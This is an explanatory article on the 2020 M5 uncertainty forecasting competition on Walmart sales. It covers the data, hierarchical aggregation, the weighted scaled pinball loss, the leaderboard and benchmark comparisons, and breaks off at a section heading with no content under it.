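# The M5 uncertainty competition: why off-the-shelf machine learning forecast well, and how far the result carries

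## What the competition asked teams to forecast

The M5 uncertainty competition was a forecasting contest held in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Several hundred teams received more than five years of daily sales data from the American retailer Walmart and had to predict sales for the next 28 days. They had to supply probabilistic forecasts, which give a range of outcomes with probabilities, rather than a single best guess for each day. The forecasts covered 42,840 series of sales, from the total across ten stores down to a single product in a single store.

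Many of the best teams used gradient boosting, as *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) notes. This standard machine-learning method adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it. Most of the leaders changed the algorithm little or not at all. But *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (de Rezende, Egert and colleagues, 2021) describes a small statistical model of count data that came sixth overall and first at the most detailed level.

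### The M competitions before 2020

M5 was the fifth in a series of forecasting competitions that the researcher Spyros Makridakis started around 1980. In the basic design, the organisers collect many time series, ask people to forecast values they cannot see, and compare the forecasts with what happened. The first competition had 1,001 time series, the third had 3,003 and the fourth, M4, had 100,000.

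The M competitions favoured simple methods until M4, in 2018, when sophisticated methods first had a clear edge. But in a 2018 article for the business school INSEAD, Makridakis and Slawek Smyl, the Uber data scientist who won M4, reported that all six pure machine-learning entries did poorly. Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods combined mostly statistical approaches. Smyl's entry, a hybrid of statistics and machine learning, beat the organisers' combination benchmark by nearly 10%.

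The earlier M competitions gave only limited evidence that pure machine learning would do poorly in M5. M4 had just six pure machine learning entries, and its series were mostly unrelated to each other, so a model trained on all of them had less to gain than one trained on the sales of a single retailer. Bojer and Meldgaard (2020) had also found that neural networks forecast well in earlier Kaggle competitions.

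### Two tracks and one final test

M5 ran from 2 March to 30 June 2020, according to the University of Nicosia's *M5 competition*, the organisers' page. It had two parallel tracks on the same data. Teams forecast one number per series per day in the accuracy track, and a median and four prediction intervals in the uncertainty track. The tracks split $100,000 in prize money equally.

Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) describe the schedule in *The M5 Accuracy competition*. Teams first received 1,913 days of sales, from 29 January 2011 to 24 April 2016. Until the end of May, they could submit up to five forecasts a day for the following 28 days and see their scores on a public leaderboard. On 1 June the organisers released the true sales for those 28 days, which extended the history to 1,941 days. The forecasts that counted were for the next 28 days, 23 May to 19 June 2016. There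 was no leaderboard for this period, so each team had to choose one submission without knowing how it would score.

The ranking depended on a single four-week window. The organisers chose it at random, but required that more than five years of data remain for training and that the validation and test periods include at least two special events. The window included Memorial Day, part of Ramadan and the NBA finals.

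Sources give different figures for the number of teams in the uncertainty track. Lokad, the supply-chain software company whose employees made up the sixth-placed team, reported 909 teams two days after the close. De Rezende and colleagues repeat the number but at one point call it "909 submissions", which cannot be right, since one team could submit many times. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) gives 892 teams, the organisers' later count in the published results. Kaggle often removes disqualified accounts after a contest ends, which may explain the difference of 17. A later Lokad newsletter gives 1,137, but this is the number of people. The accuracy track was about six times as large, with 5,507 teams.

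### The Walmart data

The data set covers 3,049 products: 1,437 foods, 1,047 household goods and 565 hobby items, which Walmart groups into seven departments. Ten stores sold them, four in California and three each in Texas and Wisconsin. Besides unit sales, teams had three kinds of supporting information:

- **Prices.** The average selling price for each product, store and week. A missing price means that the store did not sell the product that week.
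- **Calendar events.** Sporting, cultural, national and religious dates, such as the Super Bowl, Valentine's Day and Orthodox Easter.
- **SNAP days.** The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program is the federal scheme, still widely known as food stamps, that helps poor households buy food. California pays benefits on the first ten days of the month, while Texas and Wisconsin each use ten days scattered over the first fifteen. Food sales follow these dates, so the day of the month matters in a way that it would not for most retailers.

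Teams forecast sales, which are not quite the same as demand. Ziel (2021), in *M5 Competition Uncertainty*, points out that a day of zero sales can mean that nobody wanted the product, or that customers wanted it and the shelf was empty. Stock levels were missing from the competition data, and de Rezende and colleagues left out stock-outs because they could not model them properly with the data available.

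Nasios and Vogklis (2023), whose team came third in the uncertainty track, found in *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* that about 68% of daily sales figures are zero in the most detailed series, which track each product in each store. Forecasters call demand with many zero days intermittent. De Rezende and colleagues use a finer classification that also considers how much the quantities vary when a sale happens. They report that 73% of the product-store series are intermittent in the narrow sense, with gaps between sales but fairly steady quantities. Another 17% are "lumpy", with gaps and erratic quantities, and only 7% are smooth.

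The sales are also overdispersed, meaning their variance is larger than their mean. Ziel plotted variance against mean for all 30,490 product-store series, and almost all lay clearly above the line of equality. The Poisson distribution, the usual starting point for modelling counts, forces the variance to equal the mean, so it gets the number of zeros wrong for sales like these. With a mean of one sale a day, it puts the chance of a day without sales at 37%. The negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter for overdispersion, puts it at 58% if the mean is still one and the variance is three. When Ziel fitted both distributions to the M5 series, the Poisson predicted far too few zeros, and the negative binomial came much closer but did not match the number exactly.

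### Twelve ways of adding up the same sales

Teams forecast these sparse series as well as total sales grouped by place and by type of product. The organisers used every combination of these groupings, which gives 12 aggregation levels.

| Level | What one series contains | Number of series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All products, all stores | 1 |
| 2 | All products in one state | 3 |
| 3 | All products in one store | 10 |
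| 4 | One category, all stores | 3 |
| 5 | One department, all stores | 7 |
| 6 | One category in one state | 9 |
| 7 | One department in one state | 21 |
| 8 | One category in one store | 30 |
| 9 | One department in one store | 70 |
| 10 | One product, all stores | 3,049 |
| 11 | One product in one state | 9,147 |
| 12 | One product in one store | 30,490 |
| | **Total** | **42,840** |

The levels are not all nested, despite their numbering. For example, store totals (level 3) and category totals (level 4) divide the same sales in different ways. Levels 1 to 9 have 154 series between them, and the three product levels have the other 42,686. The score nevertheless gave each level equal weight, so a team could not do well on product series alone.

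### The nine quantiles

A quantile is the value that sales should stay at or below with a stated probability. If the 0.975 quantile for a product's sales tomorrow is 12 units, the forecaster puts the chance of selling 12 or fewer at 97.5%. A shop that stocked 12 units on every day with that forecast would run short about one day in forty.

*The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021) lists the nine quantiles that each team had to supply, from 0.005 to 0.995. The 0.5 quantile is the median, and the other eight form four central prediction intervals. The 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles enclose the middle 50% of outcomes, 0.165 and 0.835 enclose 67%, 0.025 and 0.975 enclose 95%, and 0.005 and 0.995 enclose 99%. With nine quantiles for each of 42,840 series on each of 28 days, a submission contained about 10.8 million numbers.

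For a slow-selling product, many of these quantiles are trivial to forecast. If a product sells nothing on 68% of days and every day looks alike, its five lowest quantiles, up to and including the median, are all zero. A forecaster can then show skill only by predicting the upper four quantiles well or by identifying days when the distribution of sales is different.

### Why the bottom level was not enough

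In the accuracy track, teams submitted forecasts for only the 30,490 series at level 12, and the organisers added these up to get forecasts for the other levels. Adding works for means, because the mean of a total is the sum of the means, but it does not work for quantiles.

Suppose two products each sell one unit on 30% of days and nothing on the other 70%. If their sales are independent, the two together sell nothing on 49% of days, one unit on 42% and two units on 9%. If they always sell on the same days, the total is zero on 70% of days and two on 30%.

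| | A | B | A and B added up | True value for the total, if independent | True value for the total, if they always sell together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.835 quantile | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In the independent case, the sum is too low for the median and too high for the 0.835 quantile, so no single correction factor would fix both. The last two columns show that the right answer depends on whether the products tend to sell on the same days, and the separate quantiles for A and B contain no information about that.

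The effect is very large across thousands of products, because the ups and downs of individual series partly cancel. Nasios and Vogklis expressed their quantiles as multiples of the median. Their 99% interval ran from 0.89 to 1.14 times the median for the grand total, while their first estimate for one product in one store ran from 0.005 to 4.07 times. Adding up the intervals for every product in every store would have given the ten stores together a range from almost no sales to four times the normal amount.

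The uncertainty track required separate forecasts for all 42,840 series. Nasios and Vogklis are less clear on this point. After introducing both tracks, they write that the rules required forecasts for only the 30,490 bottom series and that the rest followed by summation. But Makridakis and colleagues link that rule to the accuracy track's submission template, and Nasios and Vogklis themselves calculated separate quantile factors for all 12 levels, which they would not have needed if the rule had applied to the uncertainty track.

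A team with a full model of the bottom level could validly derive quantiles for higher levels by simulating many possible futures for each product in each store, summing the simulated sales, and taking the quantiles of the sums. de Rezende and colleagues did this for levels 10 and 11, assuming that different stores' sales are independent, and modelled levels 1 to 9 directly. As *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* points out, the competition did not require forecasts to be consistent across the hierarchy.

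### The benchmarks

The organisers ran six standard methods for comparison:

- **Naive** takes the last observed value as the forecast for every future day.
- **Seasonal naive (sNaive)** takes the value from the same weekday in the last observed week.
- **Simple exponential smoothing (SES)** averages past sales, with weights that shrink the further back it goes.
- **Exponential smoothing (ETS)** extends this to a family of models that can include a trend and a weekly pattern.
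- **ARIMA** predicts a series from its own recent values and recent forecast errors. Ziel identifies it as the best benchmark in the uncertainty track.
- **Kernel** smooths the histogram of past sales and reads the quantiles from the resulting curve.

All six are local models, which fit each series separately, without using data from the others. A global model trains on many series at once, so a pattern in one product's sales can inform the forecast for another. Forecasters also call this cross-learning or pooling.

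The classical methods are also poorly suited to the bottom level because they take their quantiles from a normal distribution, which is symmetrical. For product A in the example above, a normal distribution with the right mean and variance puts the 0.025 quantile at about minus 0.6 units. None of the six benchmarks used machine learning, although some of the accuracy track's 24 did. Beating the benchmarks in this track therefore meant beating local statistical methods, some of them badly suited to counts. It didn't show how much of a team's margin came from its own refinements and how much any competent global model would have gained.

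## How the forecasts were scored

The organisers ranked the teams by weighted scaled pinball loss (WSPL), where lower is better. To calculate it, they averaged the penalties for each quantile forecast on each day, put all the series on a common scale and weighted each series by its recent sales in dollars.

### The penalty for one quantile

The pinball loss depends on how far sales were from the forecast, and on which side. If u is the stated probability, q the forecast and y the number of units sold, then:

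> loss = u × (y − q) if sales are at or above the forecast
>
> loss = (1 − u) × (q − y) if sales are below the forecast

Suppose a team's 0.975 quantile for a product is 6 units. If the store sells 9, the forecast was 3 units too low and the loss is 0.975 × 3 = 2.925. If the store sells 2, the forecast was 4 units too high, but the loss is only 0.025 × 4 = 0.1. Each unit of error therefore adds 39 times as much loss when the forecast is too low as when it is too high. For the 0.025 quantile the ratio is reversed, and for the median both weights are 0.5, so the loss is half the absolute error.

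With these rates, the true quantile has the lowest expected loss. Raising a forecast by a small step increases the loss by (1 − u) times the step on days when sales are at or below the forecast, and reduces it by u times the step on days when sales are higher. If p is the chance that sales are at or below the forecast, the step lowers the expected loss as long as u(1 − p) is larger than (1 − u)p, which simplifies to p < u. The forecaster should therefore keep raising the forecast until p reaches u, which happens at the u quantile.

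The same holds for small counts. Product A in the earlier example sells one unit on 30% of days. For its 0.835 quantile, the expected loss is 0.25 for a forecast of zero and 0.12 for a forecast of one, so one is better. For the median, the expected losses are 0.15 and 0.35, so the best forecast is zero, although the product sells 0.3 units a day on average. This is why Makridakis and colleagues used squared errors in the accuracy track, where the aim was to forecast average sales. Absolute errors would have favoured methods that forecast close to zero.

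Pinball loss can also be read in terms of stock. A shop should hold the 0.975 quantile if running one unit short costs it 39 times as much as having one unit left over. Lokad describes the competition's quantiles as service-level targets. But Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, doubts that better scores improve supermarket stocks by much, because shops often can't order single units. If a shop has no stock and must order in packs of eight, forecasts of four and six units lead to the same order. Of 929 products at one European retailer, only 168 came in packs of one, and the most common pack size was 12. Kolassa did not simulate the effect on stock, and expects accuracy to matter more during promotions, when sales can be much larger than a pack.

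### From one quantile to the overall score

Raw pinball loss grows with the number of units, so the largest series would swamp the rest in a simple average. The organisers therefore divided each series' loss by its average change from one day to the next in the training data. HKUST's *M5 Forecasting* (2024), a set of course slides, gives the formula for this scaled pinball loss (SPL):

> SPL(u) = [(1/h) × Σ lossₜ(u)] ÷ [(1/(n − 1)) × Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋₁|]

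Here h is the number of days forecast, 28, and n is the number of days of history. The history starts at a product's first sale, because many products went on sale only after January 2011. Counting the empty days before the first sale would make the average change too small and the scaled loss too large.

If sales of the product in the first example change by 2 units a day on average, the loss of 2.925 becomes about 1.46 and the loss of 0.1 becomes 0.05. For the median, an SPL of 0.5 means the average error equals the average daily change.

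The last step averages the nine quantiles and adds up the series, each with its own weight w:

> WSPL = Σ wᵢ × (1/9) × [SPLᵢ(0.005) + SPLᵢ(0.025) + … + SPLᵢ(0.995)]

The weight of a series is its share of dollar sales over the last 28 days of training data, divided by 12. A product that sells one unit a day at $10 counts as much as one that sells ten a day at $1. Each aggregation level covers the same total sales, so its weights add up to one twelfth.

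The weights depend only on past sales, so the true quantiles remain the best forecasts. If the organisers had instead weighted each day by that day's sales, days without sales would have had zero weight. For the product that sells one unit on 30% of days, the best forecast for all nine quantiles would then have been one. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true distribution. *Weighted scoring rules*, a guide to the forecast-scoring software scoringrules, explains that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper.

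### What the weights do

The 154 series in levels 1 to 9 carry 75% of the weight. The 30,490 product-store series together carry 8.3%, the same as the single series for total sales, so an average product-store series carries about 0.0003%.

Makridakis and colleagues argue that the levels should have equal weight because M5 did not focus on a particular decision, so there was no obvious reason to favour one level. They add that a method must forecast well at every level to be useful to a business, especially for the series that bring in the most money. Equal weighting is reasonable for a general test of forecasting, but a team could do well without being especially good at the level 12 forecasts, which shops use to restock their shelves.

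Two simple methods that Kolassa ran on the M5 data had the same WSPL at level 12 (0.312) but very different overall scores. The first took its quantiles directly from each series' past sales and scored 0.443 overall. The second fitted a negative binomial distribution with extra zeros and scored 1.236. It did extremely badly on the largest totals, possibly because the fitting software became unstable with such large numbers.

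Because the same sales count at all 12 levels, some errors worsen a team's score much more than others. If a team's forecasts for every product are 5% too low, its forecasts for every store, state and category are also 5% too low. If its forecasts are too high for half the products and too low for the other half, most of the error cancels out in the totals. A team that derived its forecasts from the bottom level could therefore improve its score a lot by getting the overall level of sales right, even if it could not predict which products would sell.

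*Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* warns that when analysts score all series together with a scale-free measure, slow and irregular sellers typically account for much of the error, although they matter least to the business. Within the product levels, weighting by dollar sales counteracts this, but it also means that forecast accuracy on most series has little effect on the score.

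The ranking can differ considerably when every series counts equally. Chiew and Choong (2022), in *A solution for M5 Forecasting*, report that their entry came 13th by WSPL but had the best average rank across the series. The official winner was therefore not the best under every reasonable weighting. Chiew and Choong also conclude that their entry was the most accurate for the majority of series, but that doesn't quite follow, since an entry can have the best average rank by coming second or third almost everywhere.

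### Why the extreme quantiles count for little

The formula weights all nine quantiles equally, but they do not contribute equally to the score. Even a perfect forecast has some loss because sales vary from day to day, and most of this loss comes from the middle of the distribution. The table shows the expected shares of this loss for a series with normally distributed sales, which is roughly what a large total looks like, and for the product that sells one unit on 30% of days.

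| Quantiles | Share of loss, normal distribution | Share of loss, slow-selling product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.8% | 25.2% |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 37.9% | 42.0% |
| 0.165 and 0.835 | 29.6% | 27.7% |
| 0.025 and 0.975 | 7.0% | 4.2% |
| 0.005 and 0.995 | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The extreme quantiles add little to a team's total loss, even when the team forecasts them badly. If the forecast for the 0.995 quantile is too high, each extra unit adds only 0.005 to the loss on almost every day. A forecast that is too low adds 0.995 for each unit of sales above it, but sales are that high on only a few days.

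Suppose sales are normally distributed and a team gets eight quantiles right, but puts the 0.995 quantile only half as far above the mean as it should be. Sales will exceed that forecast on about 10% of days instead of 0.5%, but the total expected loss rises by just 2.3%. Putting the quantile twice as far above the mean as it should be adds only 0.7%. A median wrong by half a standard deviation adds 2.9%, more than either of these errors.

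The 28-day test period made forecasts of the upper quantiles even harder to judge. Sales should exceed a correct 0.995 quantile on one day in 200, on average, so most series would have no such day in the test period. A shop that wants to run out of stock very rarely would rely on these quantiles, but a good WSPL is weak evidence that they are right.

### How another scoring rule would change the ranking

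Pinball loss is one of several proper scoring rules, and two others are more common for complete distributions. Logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the actual outcome, so it becomes very large when something happens that the forecaster considered almost impossible. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step at the actual outcome. It equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all probabilities from 0 to 1, so it is closely related to the M5 score.

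A perfect forecast has the lowest expected loss under all of these rules, but they can rank imperfect forecasts differently. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* proves that CRPS penalizes a forecast that is too narrow less than one that is too wide by the same factor. The expected excess loss is the squared gap between the forecast and true cumulative curves, added up along the horizontal axis. For a forecast twice as wide as the truth, this squared gap has the same shape as for a forecast half as wide, but is stretched horizontally by a factor of two, so the excess loss is exactly twice as large.

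Logarithmic loss, by contrast, usually penalizes a forecast more for being too narrow than for being too wide. For normal distributions, a forecast with half the true standard deviation has about 2.5 times the excess loss of one with twice the true standard deviation.

The paper tested this on the 50 M5 submissions that the organisers published. It turned each set of nine quantiles into a full distribution, ranked the teams on every forecasting task and averaged the ranks. Teams with wider distributions placed higher under logarithmic loss, and teams with narrower ones placed higher under CRPS. In a similar test on ten Covid-19 forecasters, those with the widest and narrowest distributions moved by about two places on average.

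This comparison did not use the M5 weights, so it isn't a straightforward re-run of the competition. Converting the forecasts to full distributions is also awkward for slow-selling products, whose lower quantiles are all zero. In the Covid-19 test, the researchers discarded forecasts in which neighbouring quantiles were equal. They say they followed the same strategy for the M5 conversion. If that included discarding forecasts with equal neighbouring quantiles, it would have removed many of the product-store forecasts.

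Like the CRPS, the M5 score penalizes a forecast more for being twice as wide as it should be than for being half as wide. If sales are normally distributed and the forecast median is correct, doubling the spread of the quantiles raises the expected loss by 23%, and halving it raises the loss by 17%. The gap is smaller than under the CRPS because four of the nine M5 quantiles lie in the outer tails, where forecasts that are too narrow do worst.

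Teams could not know how variable sales would be in the test period, so they did not necessarily have reason to submit narrow forecasts on purpose. The same paper shows that this kind of uncertainty can favour wider forecasts. For an exponential distribution whose spread may turn out larger or smaller than in the training data, widening the forecast lowers the expected CRPS.

A lead of a few places in the M5 ranking may partly reflect how wide a team made its intervals and how WSPL happens to score that choice. The ranking also doesn't show whether a team's 95% intervals contained 95% of outcomes, which needs a separate check. The reanalysis can't show how much the top of the table would have changed under logarithmic loss, because its 50 teams had already been selected by WSPL. A team with wider forecasts might have done well under logarithmic loss but finished too low on WSPL for the organisers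 to publish its submission.

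## What the results showed by rank, level and quantile

### The leaderboard

The winning team, Everyday Low SPLices, scored 0.154, and the runner-up, GoodsForecast, scored 0.159. De Rezende and colleagues came sixth with 0.162. The sixth-place score is about 5% higher than the winning score, and more than half of that gap is between first and second place.

The benchmarks were much further behind. De Rezende and colleagues published their score at each of the 12 aggregation levels, with the percentage by which it improved on each benchmark. We can use these figures to calculate each benchmark's score at each level, then average over the levels to get its overall score. Doing the same with their figures for the nine quantiles gives overall scores within 0.003 of these.

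| Forecast | WSPL | Ratio to the winner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday Low SPLices (1st) | 0.154 | 1.00 |
| GoodsForecast (2nd) | 0.159 | 1.03 |
| De Rezende and colleagues (6th) | 0.162 | 1.05 |
| ARIMA | about 0.205 | 1.33 |
| ETS | about 0.206 | 1.34 |
| Seasonal naive | about 0.26 | 1.7 |
| SES | about 0.39 | 2.5 |
| Kernel | about 0.44 | 2.9 |
| Naive | about 0.60 | 3.9 |

The winner's loss was about 25% lower than that of ARIMA, the best benchmark, and the sixth-placed team's was 21% lower. A small statistical model achieved most of the boosted trees' improvement over standard methods.

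If sales are normally distributed, a 5% rise in expected loss corresponds to shifting nine perfect quantiles by about a third of a standard deviation, because a shift of d standard deviations raises the loss by a fraction of about d²/2. The 99% interval that Nasios and Vogklis used for the grand total implies a standard deviation of about 5% of sales, so the shift would be roughly 1.5% of sales. Lokad argued after the contest that even at Walmart's scale, a 5% cut in pinball loss would be almost unnoticeable in dollars. It cited experience rather than a calculation, and it had an interest in playing down the gap because its own employees came sixth.

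In the accuracy track, only 7.5% of teams beat the best benchmark, a simple method that applied exponential smoothing to each product in each store and added up the results. Kolassa acknowledges that many teams may have lost interest after a first submission. He found that the track's top entry had a lower squared error than this benchmark on only 58.5% of series. The 7.5% figure doesn't apply to the uncertainty track, which had different benchmarks and a different score.

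### What the leading teams used

The winner used LightGBM, an open-source gradient-boosting program. GoodsForecast predicted the median and the other eight quantiles separately. Nasios and Vogklis, who placed third, blended boosted trees with neural networks and then scaled their point forecasts into quantiles. De Rezende and colleagues simulated sales from negative binomial distributions. The seventh-placed team used a zero-inflated Poisson distribution, which allows for extra zeros. According to Ziel, no other team on the Kaggle forum reported using a zero-inflated distribution in its final entry. Chiew and Choong, who placed 13th, combined LightGBM with DeepAR, a neural network that outputs a probability distribution.

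In *Forecasting with trees*, Januschowski, Wang and colleagues (2021) looked at the leading entries in both tracks and found no team that reported changing the code of its boosting software. The teams spent their time on inputs, settings, validation and combining models. The researchers, most of them at Amazon, had expected neural networks to do best on data like this.

### A different order by average rank

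The organisers also ran a test called multiple comparisons with the best. It ranks the methods on each series, averages the ranks, and treats two methods as different only if their averages are further apart than chance would explain. Chiew and Choong came first, followed by the competitor Kazu, de Rezende and colleagues, and the competitor slaweks. Neither the overall winner nor the runner-up was in the top four. The sixth-placed team did not differ significantly from either Kazu or slaweks.

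Product series explain much of the change. They make up 99.6% of all series, so an average rank mostly measures how well a team forecast individual products. In Kolassa's chart of the 50 best entries at level 12, de Rezende and colleagues are first, the overall winner is second and GoodsForecast is 14th. GoodsForecast must have earned its second place overall largely at the other levels.

The test assumes the series are independent, but they overlap heavily and all cover the same four weeks, so chance differences look more significant than they are. At the awards ceremony, Chris Fry of Google raised a related concern about the single 28-day window (Rahul, 2020, *M5 Competition Virtual Awards Ceremony*). He said Google evaluates forecasts over a year so that the results cover all the holidays and are more stable.

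Other researchers can check or re-rank the leading entries because the official repository, Mcompetitions' *M5-methods*, links to the forecasts of the top 50 teams and the six benchmarks, the weights, and code that scores the forecasts by series, day and level.

### Gains were largest for the totals

The table gives the sixth-placed team's scores by level and how much lower its loss was than that of three benchmarks.

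| Level | One series contains | Score | Share of the team's loss | Gain over ARIMA | Gain over ETS | Gain over seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All sales | 0.081 | 4% | 49% | 42% | 56% |
| 2 | State | 0.097 | 5% | 34% | 39% | 52% |
| 3 | Store | 0.119 | 6% | 27% | 30% | 45% |
| 4 | Category | 0.102 | 5% | 31% | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | Department | 0.121 | 6% | 28% | 31% | 46% |
| 6 | Category in a state | 0.120 | 6% | 29% | 33% | 46% |
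| 7 | Department in a state | 0.142 | 7% | 30% | 29% | 42% |
| 8 | Category in a store | 0.141 | 7% | 21% | 23% | 41% |
| 9 | Department in a store | 0.175 | 9% | 13% | 15% | 33% |
| 10 | Product | 0.304 | 16% | 6% | 2% | 16% |
| 11 | Product in a state | 0.274 | 14% | 8% | 7% | 21% |
| 12 | Product in a store | 0.264 | 14% | 13% | 12% | 27% |

This team's 12 level scores average 0.1617, which matches the official 0.162. Levels 1 to 9 have 75% of the weight but produced 57% of the loss, because the team's scores were lower there. The three product levels produced the other 43%.

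About 84% of the lead over ARIMA came from the totals at levels 1 to 9, and only about 8% from level 12. Yet de Rezende and colleagues designed their model mainly for product-store sales, and they describe levels 10 to 12 as the bulk of the work.

Part of the gain for the totals probably came from adjusting for calendar effects. The ARIMA benchmark used only a series' own past, whereas the team adjusted its forecasts for the weekday, the day of the month, the month, food-stamp payments and events such as Easter. These effects account for much of the variation in a store's total sales, but chance matters much more for a product that sells once every few days.

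The scale of the scores fits this explanation. If a series is pure noise around a fixed mean, a perfect forecast scores about 0.165 for normally distributed sales and 0.157 for the product that sells one unit on 30% of days. The team scored 0.081 at level 1, about half of 0.165, which is possible because much of the daily change in total sales follows a predictable weekly pattern. At the product levels its scores were well above 0.165. This is partly due to forecast errors, but the weights may also contribute. Products that sell well now get larger weights, and if they sold less in the past, their past daily changes are small compared with today's variation.

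Since this team was the best at level 12, no team beat ARIMA there by more than about 13%. Ziel puts the figure at around 12% for the best entries. Kolassa was surprised that ARIMA seemed to do better at level 12 than his own benchmarks, which treated sales as whole numbers. ARIMA also did better in the recovered scores, with about 0.303 against 0.310 for his best method, which took quantiles from past sales on the same weekday. He suggests that following changes in a series over time may matter more than treating the data as counts. The sixth-placed model did both and scored 0.264.

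The team's smallest gains were at level 10, where it was only 2% better than ETS. One possible cause is the team's assumption that sales in different stores are independent. If, after calendar effects, a product's sales in any two of the ten stores had a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the total would be 4.4 times that of one store instead of 3.2 times, and the team's intervals would be much too narrow. The gain over ETS falls from 12% for one store to 7% for a state and 2% for all ten, as one would expect if this assumption were the cause. However, the gain could also fall because a product's total sales are less sparse than its sales in one store, and so suit ETS better.

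The winner's whole advantage over the sixth-placed team must have come from levels 1 to 11. De Rezende and colleagues accept that the negative binomial fitted the large totals poorly, where the variance is small compared with the mean. They mention that another competitor, Marisaka Mozz, used Student's t-distribution for levels 1 to 9.

### Gains by quantile

The sixth-placed team's results by quantile are less regular.

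| Quantile | Score | Share of the team's loss | Gain over ARIMA | Gain over ETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.020 | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.025 | 0.056 | 4% | 22% | 25% |
| 0.165 | 0.201 | 14% | 28% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 0.256 | 18% | 27% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.332 | 23% | 22% | 17% |
| 0.75 | 0.283 | 19% | 17% | 17% |
| 0.835 | 0.229 | 16% | 14% | 19% |
| 0.975 | 0.061 | 4% | 13% | 24% |
| 0.995 | 0.017 | 1% | 23% | 29% |

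According to Rahul's notes from the ceremony, Makridakis said that across the competition, forecasts improved most in the middle of the distribution and improved little or got worse in the tails. The sixth-placed team's 5% gain at the 0.005 quantile fits that summary, but its 23% gain at the 0.995 quantile does not. About 92% of the team's lead over ARIMA came from the five quantiles from 0.165 to 0.835, because the extreme quantiles count for so little in the score.

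The top five teams' scores did differ in the tails at the most detailed level, product-store sales. Januschowski and colleagues compared the teams' forecasts at this level using a different measure, the weighted quantile loss. It is twice the total pinball loss divided by total unit sales, so it ignores prices. For reference, a forecast of zero for every product on every day scores exactly twice the quantile's probability.

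| Forecast | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.165 | 0.5 | 0.995 | Mean of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.330 | 1.000 | 1.990 | 1.000 |
| 1st | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.313 | 0.699 | 0.055 | 0.336 |
| 2nd | 0.042 | 0.086 | 0.338 | 0.690 | 0.077 | 0.357 |
| 3rd | 0.019 | 0.064 | 0.334 | 0.747 | 0.074 | 0.354 |
| 4th | 0.012 | 0.055 | 0.316 | 0.713 | 0.062 | 0.347 |
| 5th | 0.011 | 0.057 | 0.353 | 0.766 | 0.068 | 0.361 |

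The winner matched a constant forecast of zero at the two lowest quantiles, and the other four did worse. Three of them also did worse than the zero forecast at the 0.165 quantile. The true low quantiles of a slow seller are zero, so there was little to gain from forecasting anything higher.

Of the five teams, GoodsForecast scored best at the median, slightly ahead of the winner, and worst at the 0.005, 0.025 and 0.995 quantiles. A team could therefore have an excellent point forecast and still score several percent worse by converting it badly into quantiles.

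### Were the quantiles calibrated?

A quantile forecast is calibrated if sales are at or below it as often as its stated probability. In *Evaluating quantile forecasts in the M5 uncertainty competition*, Chen, Gaba and colleagues (2022) evaluated the submitted quantiles at each level and compared their performance with theoretical predictions.

Counting how often sales fall at or below a quantile forecast is a good way to check it for large totals but not for slow sellers. If a product sells one unit on 30% of days and none on the rest, the correct median forecast is zero. Sales are at or below zero on 70% of days rather than 50%, so a simple count would make this forecast look too high. When sales are whole numbers, a quantile forecast is correct if sales fall below it no more often than the stated probability and at or below it at least that often.

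GoodsForecast's loss of 0.042 at the 0.005 quantile shows indirectly that its forecasts at that quantile sometimes exceeded sales. These excesses add up to at least 1.6% of all units sold. They could be tiny fractions of a unit on many days without sales, which would hardly matter to a shop, or large misses on a few days.

The two outermost quantiles accounted for 2.5% of the sixth-placed team's loss over all levels. With perfect forecasts and normally distributed sales, they would account for 1.7%, and less for the slow-selling product. This suggests that the team's outermost quantiles were less accurate than the rest, but it doesn't show whether the intervals were too narrow or in the wrong place.

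### What the organisers had predicted

Five days before the launch, the organisers submitted ten predictions about the results. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2022), in *Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M5 competition*, later compared them with the outcome. They concluded that the familiar practices of combining forecasts, using explanatory variables, and allowing for seasons and special days remained critical. Machine learning and training across many series showed "great potential", but they found that simple local methods may still be competitive for detailed series and for the tails.

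The sixth-placed team's results partly support that last finding. ETS came within 2% of the team's score for product totals, and ARIMA came within 5% at the lowest quantile. But at level 12, ARIMA's loss was about 15% higher than the team's, three times the gap between first and sixth place overall. That makes ARIMA hard to call competitive at that level, unless a retailer cares more about a method's cost and simplicity than its accuracy.

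The best method depended on the type of series, the aggregation level and the quantile, according to *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (2021). *Product sales probabilistic forecasting*, a later comparison of statistical and machine-learning methods on the M5 data, also recommends different methods for different quantiles. A retailer that needs only the upper quantiles to set its safety stock could reasonably choose a method that did not win the competition.

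In *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020), Bojer and Meldgaard predicted from earlier contests on the site that information about the hierarchy would give models trained across series a larger advantage over local models than they had in M4. The winner's 25% lead over ARIMA suggests they were right, but the sixth-placed model fitted each product-store series separately and shared only its seasonal factors across products.

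They also expected teams to produce prediction intervals by training boosted trees and neural networks with quantile loss, or by adapting the models to output distributions. Januschowski and colleagues report that the top competitors either trained on quantile loss or built intervals from the past errors of point forecasts, and did not use the available versions of boosted trees that output distributions.

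## How boosted trees forecast thousands of series with one model

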